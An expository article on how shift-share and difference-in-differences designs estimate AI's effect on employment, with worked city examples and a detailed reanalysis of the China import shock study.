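# Identifying AI's labor market effects with shift-share designs

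## How shift-share designs work and how AI studies use them

A shift-share design is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a change that reaches a whole economy at once but affects some parts more than others. Economists estimate how exposed each city, firm or occupation was to the change, then compare outcomes in the more and less exposed ones. Labor economists have long used the method to study immigration, import competition and industrial robots. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they have applied it and some related methods to artificial intelligence, with the help of data that AI companies publish on what people use their chatbots for.

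These studies look for displacement, a fall in employers' demand for workers because AI does tasks those workers did. Displacement is narrower than job loss, since firms also cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI. It is also only one of the ways AI can affect employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose work on automation supplies much of the theory here, argue that automation may reduce demand for labor even as it raises productivity, while the creation of new tasks in which people hold the advantage increases that demand. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), points out that automation also lowers prices, and that employment can grow if buyers respond by purchasing much more. A study of total employment therefore measures displacement net of these offsets, and an estimate near zero could mean either that AI had no effect or that two sizable effects canceled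 out.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Comparing firms that use AI heavily with firms that use little or none doesn't isolate AI's effect, because firms choose whether to use AI and those that choose it already differ from the rest. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched workforce records for 21,559 American firms with data on their payments to AI vendors from the corporate card company Ramp. Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster growing before they paid for any AI. Comparing them with firms that never adopted would overstate AI's effect on growth, because the adopters would probably have grown faster anyway.

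The researchers, who work at Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs, tried to address this by comparing adopters with firms that adopted later. Headcount at the heaviest spenders was 10.2 percent higher over the two years after adoption, while headcount at lighter spenders did not detectably change. The gains were larger when adopters were compared with firms that never adopted, as expected if selection inflates that comparison. Selection could still bias the comparison with later adopters, because firms also choose when to adopt. For example, a company that has just won a large contract may buy AI subscriptions and hire people in the same quarter.

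The same pattern appears in other data. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of the firm-level evidence, cites a study by Babina and coauthors in which American firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mostly by introducing new products. The growth was concentrated among larger firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that 18 percent of firms use AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Use is much more common in large firms and in knowledge-intensive sectors, and both have had their own expansions and contractions since 2022.

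Selection can also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A struggling firm might adopt AI to save money, and in a simple comparison, layoffs it would have made anyway would then look like an effect of AI. Because the bias can go either way, researchers can't correct for it by simply adjusting the raw estimate up or down.

### The outcome equation and the instrument

Economists state the problem with an equation. In the notation of Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, it is

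y_i = βx_i + γ′w_i + ε_i

The subscript i stands for the unit, say a city. The outcome y_i might be employment growth in that city, and x_i is the cause under study, say the growth of AI use among its employers. The term w_i contains the control variables, observed characteristics the economist adjusts for, such as the city's size or its residents' education, and γ contains their coefficients. The error term, ε_i, contains everything else that affects employment growth in the city. The economist wants to estimate β, the change in the outcome caused by a one-unit increase in x_i.

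An ordinary regression recovers β only if x is exogenous, meaning unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, which are in ε. This condition fails for the Ramp firms because good business prospects lead firms to buy AI and also raise hiring directly.

The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that moves the cause being studied and affects the outcome only through it. With one instrument, the estimate of β is the change in the outcome associated with the instrument divided by the associated change in the cause. Suppose a one-point rise in the instrument is associated with two points more AI use and one point less employment growth. If the instrument affects employment only through AI use, each point of AI use must have lowered growth by half a point. This conclusion depends on that assumption, which no calculation can fully verify.

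A shift-share instrument has a particular form:

z_i = Σ_k s_ik g_k

Here k indexes categories, such as occupations. The shift, g_k, is a change that is the same for every city, such as the national growth of AI use in occupation k. The share, s_ik, is the weight that links city i to that shift, such as the fraction of the city's workers in occupation k. Multiplying each shift by the city's share and adding up the products gives z_i. If the shares in each city sum to one, z_i is a weighted average of the shifts. If they sum to less, as happens when the shares cover only some industries, z_i also depends on their sum, which matters a good deal in the research on Chinese imports.

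Shift-share instruments are often named after Timothy Bartik, who used one in a 1991 book on local economic development. He wanted to know how local wages respond to local employment, so he needed changes in employment that came from employers' demand rather than from people moving in. His instrument combined each region's mix of industries with each industry's national growth rate. Borusyak and colleagues trace such instruments to work by Freeman in the 1970s. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (Park, 2025) describes a 1957 study by Perloff that used the same arithmetic only for description, splitting each state's income into the part predicted from its mix of industries and a remainder. About one in eight instruments featured in National Bureau of Economic Research working papers is now explicitly a shift-share.

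Park also notes that the formula fills gaps in the data. Detailed figures on AI use by city are scarce, but national scores by occupation exist, as do counts of each city's workers by occupation. Many AI studies therefore skip the instrumental step and use the shift-share variable directly in place of x. This is legitimate, but it changes the meaning of β, which now measures the effect of exposure to AI. That effect combines how much exposure raises actual AI use with how that use affects jobs.

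### An example with two cities

Take two imaginary cities and three occupations. In city A, 10 percent of workers are programmers, 30 percent are clerks and 60 percent are cooks. In city B the figures are 2, 20 and 78 percent. Suppose that national data give programmers a usage score of 0.8, clerks 0.4 and cooks 0. Then

exposure of A = 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.20

exposure of B = 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.78 × 0 = 0.096

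With several hundred such cities, the economist would plot employment growth against exposure and fit a line, whose slope is the estimate of β. If the slope were −5, a city like A would have grown about half a percentage point less than a city like B (5 × 0.104 = 0.52). The economist would be comparing places with many programmers and clerks to places with many cooks, and attributing the difference in their growth to AI.

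Programmers account for 0.064 of the 0.104 gap between the cities, and clerks for the other 0.04. More than 60 percent of the gap therefore comes from an occupation that employs a tenth of the workers in A and a fiftieth in B. A slump in technology hiring that had nothing to do with AI would hit A harder and look like displacement. Cooks add nothing to either city's sum, but they matter just as much because they are the comparison group. If restaurants were still recovering from the pandemic, B would grow faster, and the difference would again look like an effect of AI. Adding cities does not solve this problem, because three hundred cities with the same three occupations still provide only three shifts.

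The slope also doesn't capture changes that both cities share. If AI made employers everywhere a little slower to hire, growth would fall by the same amount in A and B, and the slope would not change. The design estimates a relative effect, the difference in outcomes between more and less exposed units. Estimating the effect on the whole economy requires further assumptions.

### Where the scores come from

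The example took its scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 as given. Nearly all real scores start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks occupations down into tasks. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere based the best-known score on a release that lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Each task belongs to a single occupation, but O*NET also groups tasks into broader work activities that many occupations share. The grouping can be rough. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing checks for patrons and an online merchant e-mailing an order confirmation.

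A capability score rates how much of an occupation's work AI could do, without observing whether anyone uses it. For *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), human annotators and GPT-4 judged whether a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half at equal quality. A task counts as 1 if the model alone would save that much time, 0.5 if the saving would require additional software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The paper also includes variants that count the middle group as 0 or as 1. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them rated 1 and four rated 0.5, would score 0.4. By the human ratings, the average occupation scored 0.30. The paper states that its measure does not separate tasks where AI helps the worker from tasks where it replaces the worker, so a high score is not in itself a forecast of displacement.

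The ratings also depend on who or what does the rating, and when. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication in which three models current in 2026 applied the same rubric, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental with physical work, so the ranking of occupations also changed. A regression could absorb a difference in the general level by rescaling, but a different ranking changes the comparison between more and less exposed occupations.

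A usage share is the observed fraction of a platform's conversations assigned to a task or occupation. Anthropic published the first set for its model Claude in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025). It matched over four million conversations to O*NET tasks, and software development and writing made up nearly half of them. It classed 57 percent of use as augmentation, in which the person learns or works back and forth with the model, and 43 percent as automation, in which the person hands the request over. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) was also using longer sessions in which Claude works as an agent, and traffic from companies that build Claude into their own software.

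In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) classified 200,000 Microsoft Copilot conversations from January to September 2024 by work activity. Researchers have done the same with work-related ChatGPT messages. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), recording information and making decisions were among the leading uses in nearly every occupation. If so, occupations may differ less in this kind of activity data than in the Claude figures, which would leave less variation for a design that relies on differences between occupations.

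Two features of usage shares matter for displacement. First, the people on a platform are not a representative sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4 percent of American employment. Second, the conversations assigned to an occupation may come from people in other occupations. In *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI, Chin and Richmond (2026) matched ChatGPT messages to the sender's stated occupation. After excluding generic work such as writing e-mails, they found that 43.5 percent of the remaining messages concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation.

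Whether the second mismatch is an error depends on what a study is trying to measure. When a designer has ChatGPT write a script that an engineer used to write, a task-based measure counts the use under engineering. That may be right for a study of displacement, since demand for engineers might fall, but it is wrong for a study of whether workers who use AI fare better or worse, because the user is a designer.

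### Three designs that use an exposure score

An exposure score is any number that ranks occupations by how much of their work AI can do, how much AI is used for it, or both. AI studies use these scores in three ways that look similar but require different assumptions.

The two-city example is a proper shift-share design. The units are regions or firms, the shares are the fractions of their workers in each occupation, and the shifts are the occupation scores. A law office and a bakery, like two cities, face the same national scores but differ in exposure because their workers are in different occupations. With hundreds of occupations there are nominally hundreds of shifts, but many of them move together. Programmers, web developers and database administrators are all affected by how the technology industry is doing, so counting them as three separate pieces of evidence would overstate how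 much evidence the data provide.

Other studies never leave the level of the occupation. They multiply each occupation's score by an indicator that equals 0 before a certain date and 1 after it, usually the release of ChatGPT:

y_ot = β(E_o × Post_t) + α_o + δ_t + ε_ot

Here y_ot is the outcome for occupation o in period t, E_o is the exposure score and Post_t is the before/after indicator. The term α_o controls for permanent differences between occupations, and δ_t controls for changes common to all occupations in a given period. This is a difference-in-differences design, which compares how outcomes changed in more and less exposed groups. If employment grew by 3 percent in exposed occupations after the release and by 5 percent in unexposed ones, the estimate is −2 percentage points. Yin and Ogut run a regression of this type on survey records covering 13.1 million person-years from 2015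 to 2024.

The estimate is valid only under parallel trends, the assumption that the two groups would have changed alike without AI. In data from just before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic's economists found that workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more than workers with no exposure, and that 17.4 percent of them held graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. α_o removes differences in levels, so these gaps do not by themselves violate the assumption, but groups this different tend to react differently to the same events. The pandemic, for example, raised unemployment much more among the less exposed, who more often had to work in person.

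The before/after design is a special case of the shift-share formula with a single shift. Borusyak and colleagues show that when only one shift differs from zero, the sum reduces to one share times a constant, and using that share alone gives numerically the same estimate. In the AI case, the exposure score serves as the share, and the arrival of generative AI is the one shift. Because there are no other shifts to average out a coincidence, β also picks up the effect of anything else that changed around the end of 2022 and affected office work differently from kitchen work. Most studies that link exposure to employment share this weakness, which Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* explains for a policy audience.

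The formula also turns up one level further down, inside the score itself. Some occupation scores are sums over tasks:

E_o = Σ_τ ω_oτ u_τ

where ω_oτ is the fraction of working time that occupation o spends on task τ, and u_τ measures how much people use AI for that task. Suppose a clerk spends half the day on data entry, with a usage measure of 0.6, a quarter on correspondence, with 0.4, and a quarter at a service counter, with 0. The clerk's score is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.40, the figure in the two-city example. Anthropic's measure averages over tasks by time in this way, after a series of adjustments to the usage data.

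The Copilot score of Tomlinson and colleagues is similar but weights by importance instead of time. It sums over the work activities that each make up at least 0.05 percent of usage. Each activity contributes the product of three numbers: how often Copilot completed the task, how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and how important the activity is to the occupation.

Such a sum has shifts in the proper sense only if the O*NET items it adds up are shared across occupations. Tomlinson and colleagues add up work activities, which are shared, so a rise in AI use for, say, explaining technical information raises the score of every occupation that does it. That rise is a change common to all units. Scores built from O*NET tasks have no common shifts, because each task belongs to only one occupation. These scores are calculated like a shift-share, but the result is equivalent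 to assigning each occupation its own number.

A study can also combine the three uses by building an occupation score from tasks, averaging it over a city's workforce and multiplying the result by a before/after indicator. Yin and Ogut, for instance, rebuild a score that contains Claude usage shares and then use it in a before/after regression. Building the score from thousands of tasks doesn't make that regression more credible, because it still has only one date and one shift. Judging a study therefore requires identifying the level at which it makes its comparison, whatever the formula for its main variable.

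A causal reading can rest on the shifts if there are many of them and they are as good as randomly assigned to occupations. A city's exposure is then as good as random, even though its mix of jobs is not. A causal reading can instead rest on the shares, however the shifts were determined. This requires that cities with many programmers and cities with few would have followed parallel trends without AI, and that the same is true for other occupations, such as clerks and cooks.

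## The China shock study and identification from the shifts

Econometricians developed the argument for relying on the shifts largely by studying one case, the surge in Chinese exports after 1990. The surge affected some American towns much more than others, because some made furniture or toys and others made goods that China did not yet export. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) used this variation to estimate how import competition affected local employment. Econometricians have since reanalyzed its data many times, and most of the rules for judging shift-share studies of AI come from those reanalyses.

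### The design and its main estimates

The units are 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that each form a local labor market, observed over 1990–2000 and 2000–2007. The outcome is the change in manufacturing employment as a percentage of the working-age population, scaled to ten years. The cause under study is the growth of imports from China, measured in thousands of dollars per worker. The economists assigned this growth to each zone according to its mix of 397 manufacturing industries. An industry's share is its fraction of all employment in the zone, including services.

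American imports from China would make poor shifts. If an American industry declines for domestic reasons, buyers turn to Chinese suppliers, so imports rise and jobs disappear in the same towns even though China did not cause the decline. Autor, Dorn and Hanson therefore built an instrument from the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. A productivity gain in Chinese factories raises sales to Denmark as well as to the United States, while a problem specific to an American industry should have little effect on what Danes buy. The instrument can't remove the influence of changes that affect the same industry in all rich countries at once, such as a new labor-saving machine.

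They originally described the instrument as dividing each industry's import growth among zones in proportion to where its workers were. Writing L for employment and ΔM for import growth, the contribution of industry k to zone i is

(L_ik / L_k) × ΔM_k / L_i = (L_ik / L_i) × (ΔM_k / L_k)

The right-hand side has the shift-share form because it multiplies each industry's share of local employment by import growth per worker in that industry. In the online appendix to their practical guide, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) explain that the rewriting matters because larger industries tend to have larger dollar changes in imports, so nobody could plausibly treat those changes as randomly assigned. Import growth per worker is a better candidate for that assumption.

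The coefficient in the main specification is −0.596, which means that an additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered manufacturing employment by about 0.6 percentage points of the working-age population. Few of those workers seem to have found other jobs nearby. The same $1,000 raised the unemployed share of the population by about 0.22 points and the share outside the labor force by about 0.55, while employment outside manufacturing fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount. Autor, Dorn and Hanson calculated that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment over the period. That is a national figure, whereas the design estimates only relative effects across local areas.

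### Why random shifts can be enough

Towns that make furniture differ from towns that make aircraft in schooling, immigration and long-run growth, so the shares are clearly not random. In *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018), Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel show that this need not matter. Suppose a lottery had set import growth in every industry. Furniture would be as likely to draw a high number as aircraft, whatever was happening in furniture towns. If every shift has the same expected value μ, and the shares in each zone sum to one, then the expected exposure of zone i is

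E[z_i] = Σ_k s_ik μ = μ

Every zone is equally likely to end up with high exposure, whether its economy is declining or thriving.

Borusyak and colleagues describe a real lottery of this kind, a public works program in Addis Ababa that offered well-paid jobs to residents of randomly selected neighborhoods. Private employers elsewhere in the city could lose workers to the program, so researchers measured each local labor market's exposure as the fraction of its commuters who lived in selected neighborhoods. The selection of neighborhoods was random even though commuting patterns were not. Private wages rose considerably in the more exposed labor markets.

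The argument requires the shifts to be uncorrelated with ε̄_k, the average across zones of the unobserved causes of employment growth, weighted by how much of industry k each zone has. Chinese import growth wasn't randomly assigned, but strictly it didn't have to be. The condition would fail if Chinese exports had grown fastest in industries located in places that were going to lose manufacturing jobs anyway. This is a real possibility, since China might have specialized in low-skill industries that were already shrinking in the United States.

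Relying on the shifts nevertheless leaves fewer threats to identification. Many forces other than imports, such as automation and changes in what consumers buy, also affect towns through their industries. Any of them would be a problem if identification relied on the shares, but when it relies on the shifts, automation is a problem only if it advanced fastest in the industries where Chinese imports also grew fastest.

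### The same estimate from a regression on industries

It may seem odd that industries should matter so much when the regression has one row per commuting zone. Borusyak and colleagues prove that the regional estimate is numerically identical to one from a regression with one row per industry. The proof takes two lines. Let y_i⊥ and x_i⊥ be the parts of the outcome and of the cause that the control variables do not explain. The regional estimate is then

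β̂ = Σ_i z_i y_i⊥ / Σ_i z_i x_i⊥

Replace z_i with Σ_k s_ik g_k and add up over zones before adding up over industries. The result is

β̂ = Σ_k s_k g_k ȳ_k / Σ_k s_k g_k x̄_k

Here s_k is industry k's average share across zones, and ȳ_k and x̄_k are averages of y_i⊥ and x_i⊥ that give most weight to the zones where industry k is largest. When the shares sum to one, this is the formula for an instrumental variable regression across industries, with the shifts as the instrument and the average shares as weights.

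The two cities from the earlier example show the arithmetic. City A grew 0.52 points less than city B, so it was 0.26 below their average and B was 0.26 above. Programmers made up 10 percent of workers in A and 2 percent in B, which gives A five-sixths of the weight in the programmers' average. Their average growth is therefore −0.173, and their average exposure, also relative to the mean, is 0.0347. The corresponding figures are −0.052 and 0.0104 for clerks. Cooks drop out because their score is zero. Weighting by average shares of 6 and 25 percent and by scores of 0.8 and 0.4 gives

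β̂ = (0.06 × 0.8 × −0.173 + 0.25 × 0.4 × −0.052) / (0.06 × 0.8 × 0.0347 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.0104) ≈ −5

which is the slope of the line through the two cities.

The figure of −0.173 is the average employment growth of the places where programmers are concentrated, not the growth of programmers' own employment. An economist can compute the same kind of average for outcomes that industries don't have, such as the local marriage rate. The estimate also still describes an effect on regions. If laid-off furniture workers take jobs in local warehouses, the zone's outcome includes those jobs, whereas a conventional comparison of employment in furniture with employment in other industries would miss much of that movement.

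### Counting the shifts

Randomly assigning import shocks to industries protects against coincidence only if there are many industries. With only three, the industry with the fastest import growth could easily happen to be located in declining towns, no matter how many towns there are.

The number of industries overstates the protection when a few of them dominate. Borusyak and colleagues recommend reporting the effective number of shifts, which is one divided by the sum of squared average shares. In the two-city example, programmers, clerks and cooks have average shares of 6, 25 and 69 percent, so

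1 / (0.06² + 0.25² + 0.69²) = 1 / 0.5422 ≈ 1.8

The three occupations provide less variety than two equally large ones would. The calculation also assumes that the shifts are unrelated. If some move together, the economist should add up the shares within each related group before squaring, which lowers the number further.

The China study does well on this count within manufacturing. It has 794 shifts, one for each industry in each period, and Borusyak and colleagues calculate an effective number of 191.6. Import growth was somewhat correlated among closely related industries and between periods, but there was little sign of correlation across broader sectors. Treating each of 136 groups of related industries as a single shift across both periods reduces the effective number to 58.4. In Borusyak and colleagues' simulations, an effective number of 20 was still tolerable, because a test meant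 to give a false positive 5 percent of the time did so about 7 percent of the time.

The design needs exposure to differ between places as well as a large effective number of shifts. A zone with a little of every industry gets close to the average shift, whatever the individual shifts turn out to be, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate. The method works best when most places specialize in a few industries and those industries differ from place to place. American manufacturing fits this description fairly well. It is less clear that occupations do, since every city needs clerks and cooks.

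AI studies that compare occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT have only one shift, so they cannot use this argument.

### The problem of incomplete shares

Services faced essentially no import competition from China, so the shares in the instrument cover only manufacturing. They sum to S_i, the fraction of a zone's workers in manufacturing, and this breaks the lottery argument. Even with perfectly random shifts, expected exposure is now

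E[z_i] = μ S_i

so it is higher wherever manufacturing is a larger part of the local economy.

Two zones could have the same mix of industries within manufacturing but different shares of their workers in factories, say 10 percent in the first and 30 percent in the second. The average shift in the China data is about $7,400 per worker. If every manufacturing industry had exactly this shift, exposure would be $740 in the first zone and $2,220 in the second. The regression would treat this gap as a difference in Chinese competition, although it comes only from their different manufacturing shares. Manufacturing employment was also falling for other reasons, and that decline could affect a larger share of workers in the second zone.

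Borusyak and colleagues show that the problem can also be described as having too few shifts. Adding services back into the formula as one industry with a shift of zero reduces the effective number of shifts from 191.6 to 3.5, because that industry accounts for 72 percent of employment in the first period and 80 percent in the second. Much of the comparison is then between manufacturing and everything else.

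The remedy is to control for S_i, so that the regression compares zones with the same manufacturing share but different industries within manufacturing. The control must be measured at the same date as the shares in the instrument. Autor, Dorn and Hanson controlled for manufacturing's share of employment at the start of each period, but the shares in their instrument were ten years older, so their control was highly correlated with S_i but not identical to it.

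Borusyak and colleagues advise against the alternative of rescaling the shares to sum to one, because a zone with two small factories could then appear as exposed as a zone full of them. The instrument would vary widely among zones with almost no actual exposure to imports, and so would predict exposure less well.

The control for S_i also needs a separate coefficient in each period. The average shift was about $3,600 per worker in the 1990s and $12,600 in the 2000s, after China had joined the World Trade Organization. A zone with 20 percent of its workers in manufacturing therefore has an expected exposure of $720 in the first period and $2,520 in the second. American manufacturing also declined faster in the second period, for reasons that may include automation and weaker demand. With a single coefficient on S_i, the estimated effect of Chinese imports would include this faster decline.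 Ordinary period controls do not prevent this, because they remove only changes that were equal in all zones, and a faster decline in manufacturing affects manufacturing zones most.

The same difficulty can arise with AI even though occupation shares sum to one. In the two-city example, cooks correspond to services because they are most of the workforce and their score is zero. If most manual occupations score near zero, a city's exposure largely tracks its fraction of office workers. Controlling for that fraction would limit the comparison to differences within office work and leave much less variation.

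### The corrected estimates

The table shows how the coefficient changes with the controls. All the standard errors allow for related errors among zones with similar industries.

| Controls | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original controls, with manufacturing share at the start of each period | −0.596 | 0.114 |
| Manufacturing share measured ten years earlier | −0.489 | 0.100 |
| The earlier share, with a separate coefficient for each period | −0.267 | 0.099 |
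| As in the previous row, without the original regional characteristics | −0.314 | 0.107 |
| Separate-period control and regional characteristics, plus ten broad industry groups | −0.310 | 0.134 |
| Separate-period control and regional characteristics, plus industries' wages, capital and technology | −0.290 | 0.129 |
| Separate-period control and regional characteristics, plus the local share of each industry | −0.432 | 0.205 |

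Correcting the date of the control changes the estimate modestly. Letting the control's coefficient vary by period then nearly halves the estimate, to −0.267, which is 45 percent of the original. If the original coefficient implies that China explains a quarter of the manufacturing decline, the same calculation with the corrected coefficient gives about 11 percent. Borusyak and colleagues note in their practical guide that the reduction is especially large for total employment, for which the original study also found substantial losses.

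The estimate is negative in every row, but its plausible size varies widely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the −0.267 estimate runs from about −0.46 to −0.07. The last row uses only changes in import growth within each industry between the two periods. Its interval, from −0.83 to −0.03, includes both the original estimate and the corrected one.

The smaller figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth, either. Chinese competition may have contributed to the faster decline of manufacturing as a whole in the 2000s. The period-specific control removes that contribution along with everything else that happened to manufacturing in those years, because the data can't separate them. I would read −0.267 as the part of the effect that the design supports. Attributing the difference between it and −0.596 to Chinese competition would require another argument.

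### Testing whether the shifts look random

Economists can't directly test whether import growth was unrelated to unobserved causes of decline, but they can check whether it was related to observed ones. Borusyak and colleagues report that the China data pass most such tests. At the industry level, they compared import growth with five characteristics from 1990 or 1991: the share of production workers, capital intensity, wages, and the shares of investment going to computers and to high-tech equipment. None of these relationships was significant at the 5 percent level.

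The two technology measures came closest to statistical significance, at 1.6 and 1.8 standard errors from zero. If anything, industries with more import growth tended to have invested more in computers and high-tech equipment. Automation is the most obvious rival explanation for the job losses, so this result is less reassuring than the other three. Controlling for all five characteristics leaves the coefficient at −0.290, which is somewhat reassuring.

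Two of the seven tests at the commuting-zone level failed. More exposed zones had more foreign-born residents, by 2.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of the instrument. Their manufacturing employment had also grown faster in the 1970s, though not in the 1980s. Autor, Dorn and Hanson had found the same pattern and argued that the 1970s were too distant to matter and that the 1980s were more informative because they came just before China's rise. The 1970s relationship is also in the opposite direction from the later decline in manufacturing employment, so a simple continuation of old trends can't explain that decline.

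A further check uses import growth in each of the eight countries as a separate shift. If all eight shifts are valid, the resulting estimates should differ only by chance. Borusyak and colleagues could not reject this hypothesis (p = 0.142). However, the test could miss bias from a technological change common to all rich countries, because it would bias all eight estimates in the same direction.

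### Other data and other channels

Better controls address possible bias in the China coefficient. Other studies examine what the coefficient leaves out, and they have changed conclusions about total employment more than conclusions about manufacturing employment.

Bloom, Handley, Kurmann and colleagues (2024), in *The China Shock Revisited*, used confidential Census Bureau records on individual establishments and also found that manufacturing employment fell more in exposed areas. But about 40 percent of the effect came from establishments that stayed open and switched their main activity from manufacturing to services such as research, management and wholesale trade. Areas with well-educated workforces gained many service jobs, while much of the Midwest and South gained few. Part of the measured manufacturing loss was therefore a change in how the statistics classified a workplace. Occupation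 data could mislead similarly if employers give a new job title to programmers who now supervise AI.

Imports can also create jobs, because American firms buy Chinese parts. In *Re-examining the Effects of Trading with China on Local Labor Markets*, Wang, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2018) added a measure of how much local employers benefited from cheaper inputs. With this channel included, the total effect of trade with China on local employment changed from negative to positive, mainly through jobs outside manufacturing. Direct competition still destroyed jobs. The result depends on a second shift-share variable, which needs its own argument for why its shifts are as good as random.

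Export growth can also offset job losses from imports. In *US Exports and Employment*, Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019) confirmed that Chinese imports reduced American employment, but estimated that growth in US exports to the world largely made up for the loss. In *The Rise of the East and the Far East*, Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum (2014) studied Germany's trade with China and Eastern Europe. Regions with import-competing industries lost jobs, as in the United States, but export-oriented regions gained more jobs than those regions lost. Trade with Eastern Europe accounted for nearly all of the net gain.

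Trade links between regions have the opposite effect. Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2021) estimated that a commuting zone's own exposure to China had large effects, and that other zones' exposure had further effects in the same direction. Comparing more and less exposed zones would miss some of the effect of other zones' exposure, so the sign is unchanged but the total loss could be larger than the original design implies.

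In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson extended their analysis to 2019. They found that manufacturing employment, the overall employment rate and income per person were all still lower in exposed zones nearly a decade after the growth in Chinese import competition had leveled off. The losses lasted far longer than many economists had expected.

*Places versus People* (2025), which the three wrote with Jones and Setzler, tracks individual workers as well as places and complicates that account. After 2010, the number of jobs in exposed places more than recovered, although the employment rate stayed low and manufacturing kept shrinking. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, education and retail, and went largely to immigrants and to people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived. Few former factory workers moved into these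 jobs. This changes how to interpret a regional estimate, because a place can regain all its jobs without the people who lost theirs returning to work.

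## Identification from the shares: the China shock and immigration studies reanalyzed

AI studies that compare occupations before and after ChatGPT have only one shift, so they have to rely on the shares for identification. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020) proved in *Bartik Instruments* that a shift-share estimate is a weighted sum of simpler estimates, each of which uses a single share as the instrument. Relying on the shares therefore means assuming parallel trends for every share that carries much weight, and economists can calculate which shares those are.

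### One estimate for each share

The result is easiest to see with two industries. If their shares sum to one in every place, the second share is one minus the first, and the instrument becomes

z_i = s_i1 g_1 + s_i2 g_2 = g_2 + (g_1 − g_2) s_i1

Only s_i1 differs between places. The shifts set the scale of the instrument, which cancels out when the economist divides the change in the outcome by the change in the cause. The shift-share instrument therefore gives the same estimate as using the first industry's share as the instrument.

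With more industries the shifts do affect the estimate, but only by determining how much each share counts. The derivation starts from the formula that Borusyak and colleagues turned into a regression on industries:

β̂ = Σ_i z_i y_i⊥ / Σ_i z_i x_i⊥

Replacing z_i with Σ_k s_ik g_k and collecting the terms that belong to each share gives

β̂ = Σ_k α_k β̂_k

where

β̂_k = Σ_i s_ik y_i⊥ / Σ_i s_ik x_i⊥

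α_k = g_k Σ_i s_ik x_i⊥ / Σ_m g_m Σ_i s_im x_i⊥

Here β̂_k is the estimate from using share k alone as the instrument, and α_k is that share's Rotemberg weight, named after Julio Rotemberg, who derived the decomposition in 1983. The weights sum to one, although some can be negative. A share gets a large weight if its shift is large and places with more of that industry also have more of the cause under study.

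The weight also determines how much of the bias from an invalid share carries into the overall estimate. If a share has a weight of 0.5 and an outside influence biases its own estimate by 2, the overall estimate is off by 1.

### An example with three cities

With only two cities, every share gives the same estimate, so we add a third city, C, to the earlier example. In C, 2 percent of workers are programmers, 33 percent are clerks and 65 percent are cooks, which makes its exposure 0.148, halfway between A and B. Employment grows by 1.00 percent in A, 1.52 percent in B and 1.65 percent in C, and the slope is still −5.

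Programmers make up 10 percent of workers in A and 2 percent in each of the other cities, so the programmer share compares A with the average of B and C. A grew 0.585 points less and had 0.078 more exposure, which gives an estimate of −7.5. The clerk share gives −1. The Rotemberg weights are 0.62 for programmers and 0.38 for clerks, and

0.62 × (−7.5) + 0.38 × (−1) ≈ −5

In one comparison exposure looks very harmful, and in the other it hardly matters. The overall slope conceals this.

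Cooks have no weight here only because their score is zero. When shares sum to one, subtracting the same number from every score changes the weights but not the slope. To fix the weights, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend subtracting the average shift, which is 0.4 in this example. Programmers then score 0.4, clerks 0 and cooks −0.4. The weights become 0.31 for programmers, 0 for clerks and 0.69 for cooks, whose share alone gives an estimate of −3.9. Cooks, the least exposed occupation, now have most of the weight, so a problem in the restaurant business could bias the estimate more than a problem in software.

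### What exogenous shares require

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues argue that exogenous shares can be a plausible assumption even though a town's mix of industries is the product of its whole economic history, because the assumption concerns changes rather than levels. Furniture towns can be poorer than aircraft towns, as long as employment in both would have changed at the same rate without the cause under study. This is the parallel trends assumption, applied to each share in turn.

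If the shares are exogenous, a single shift is enough, and it doesn't matter where the shift came from. But researchers have to defend the particular shares they use, and many don't. Park found that only about half of the shift-share articles published in political science since 2021 cite either framework, and that many of those state the assumption without arguing for it or testing it.

It isn't always clear whether a study's identification comes from the shares or from random shifts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest looking at how the researchers explain their design. An explanation that uses two industries, or emphasizes a few important ones, suggests that identification comes from the shares, because the argument from random shifts works only with many industries. They interpret the China study as relying on the shares. Autor, Dorn and Hanson emphasized that Chinese exports were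 concentrated in low-skill, labor-intensive industries, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues find it hard to imagine a model of the Chinese economy in which the pattern of exports is random.

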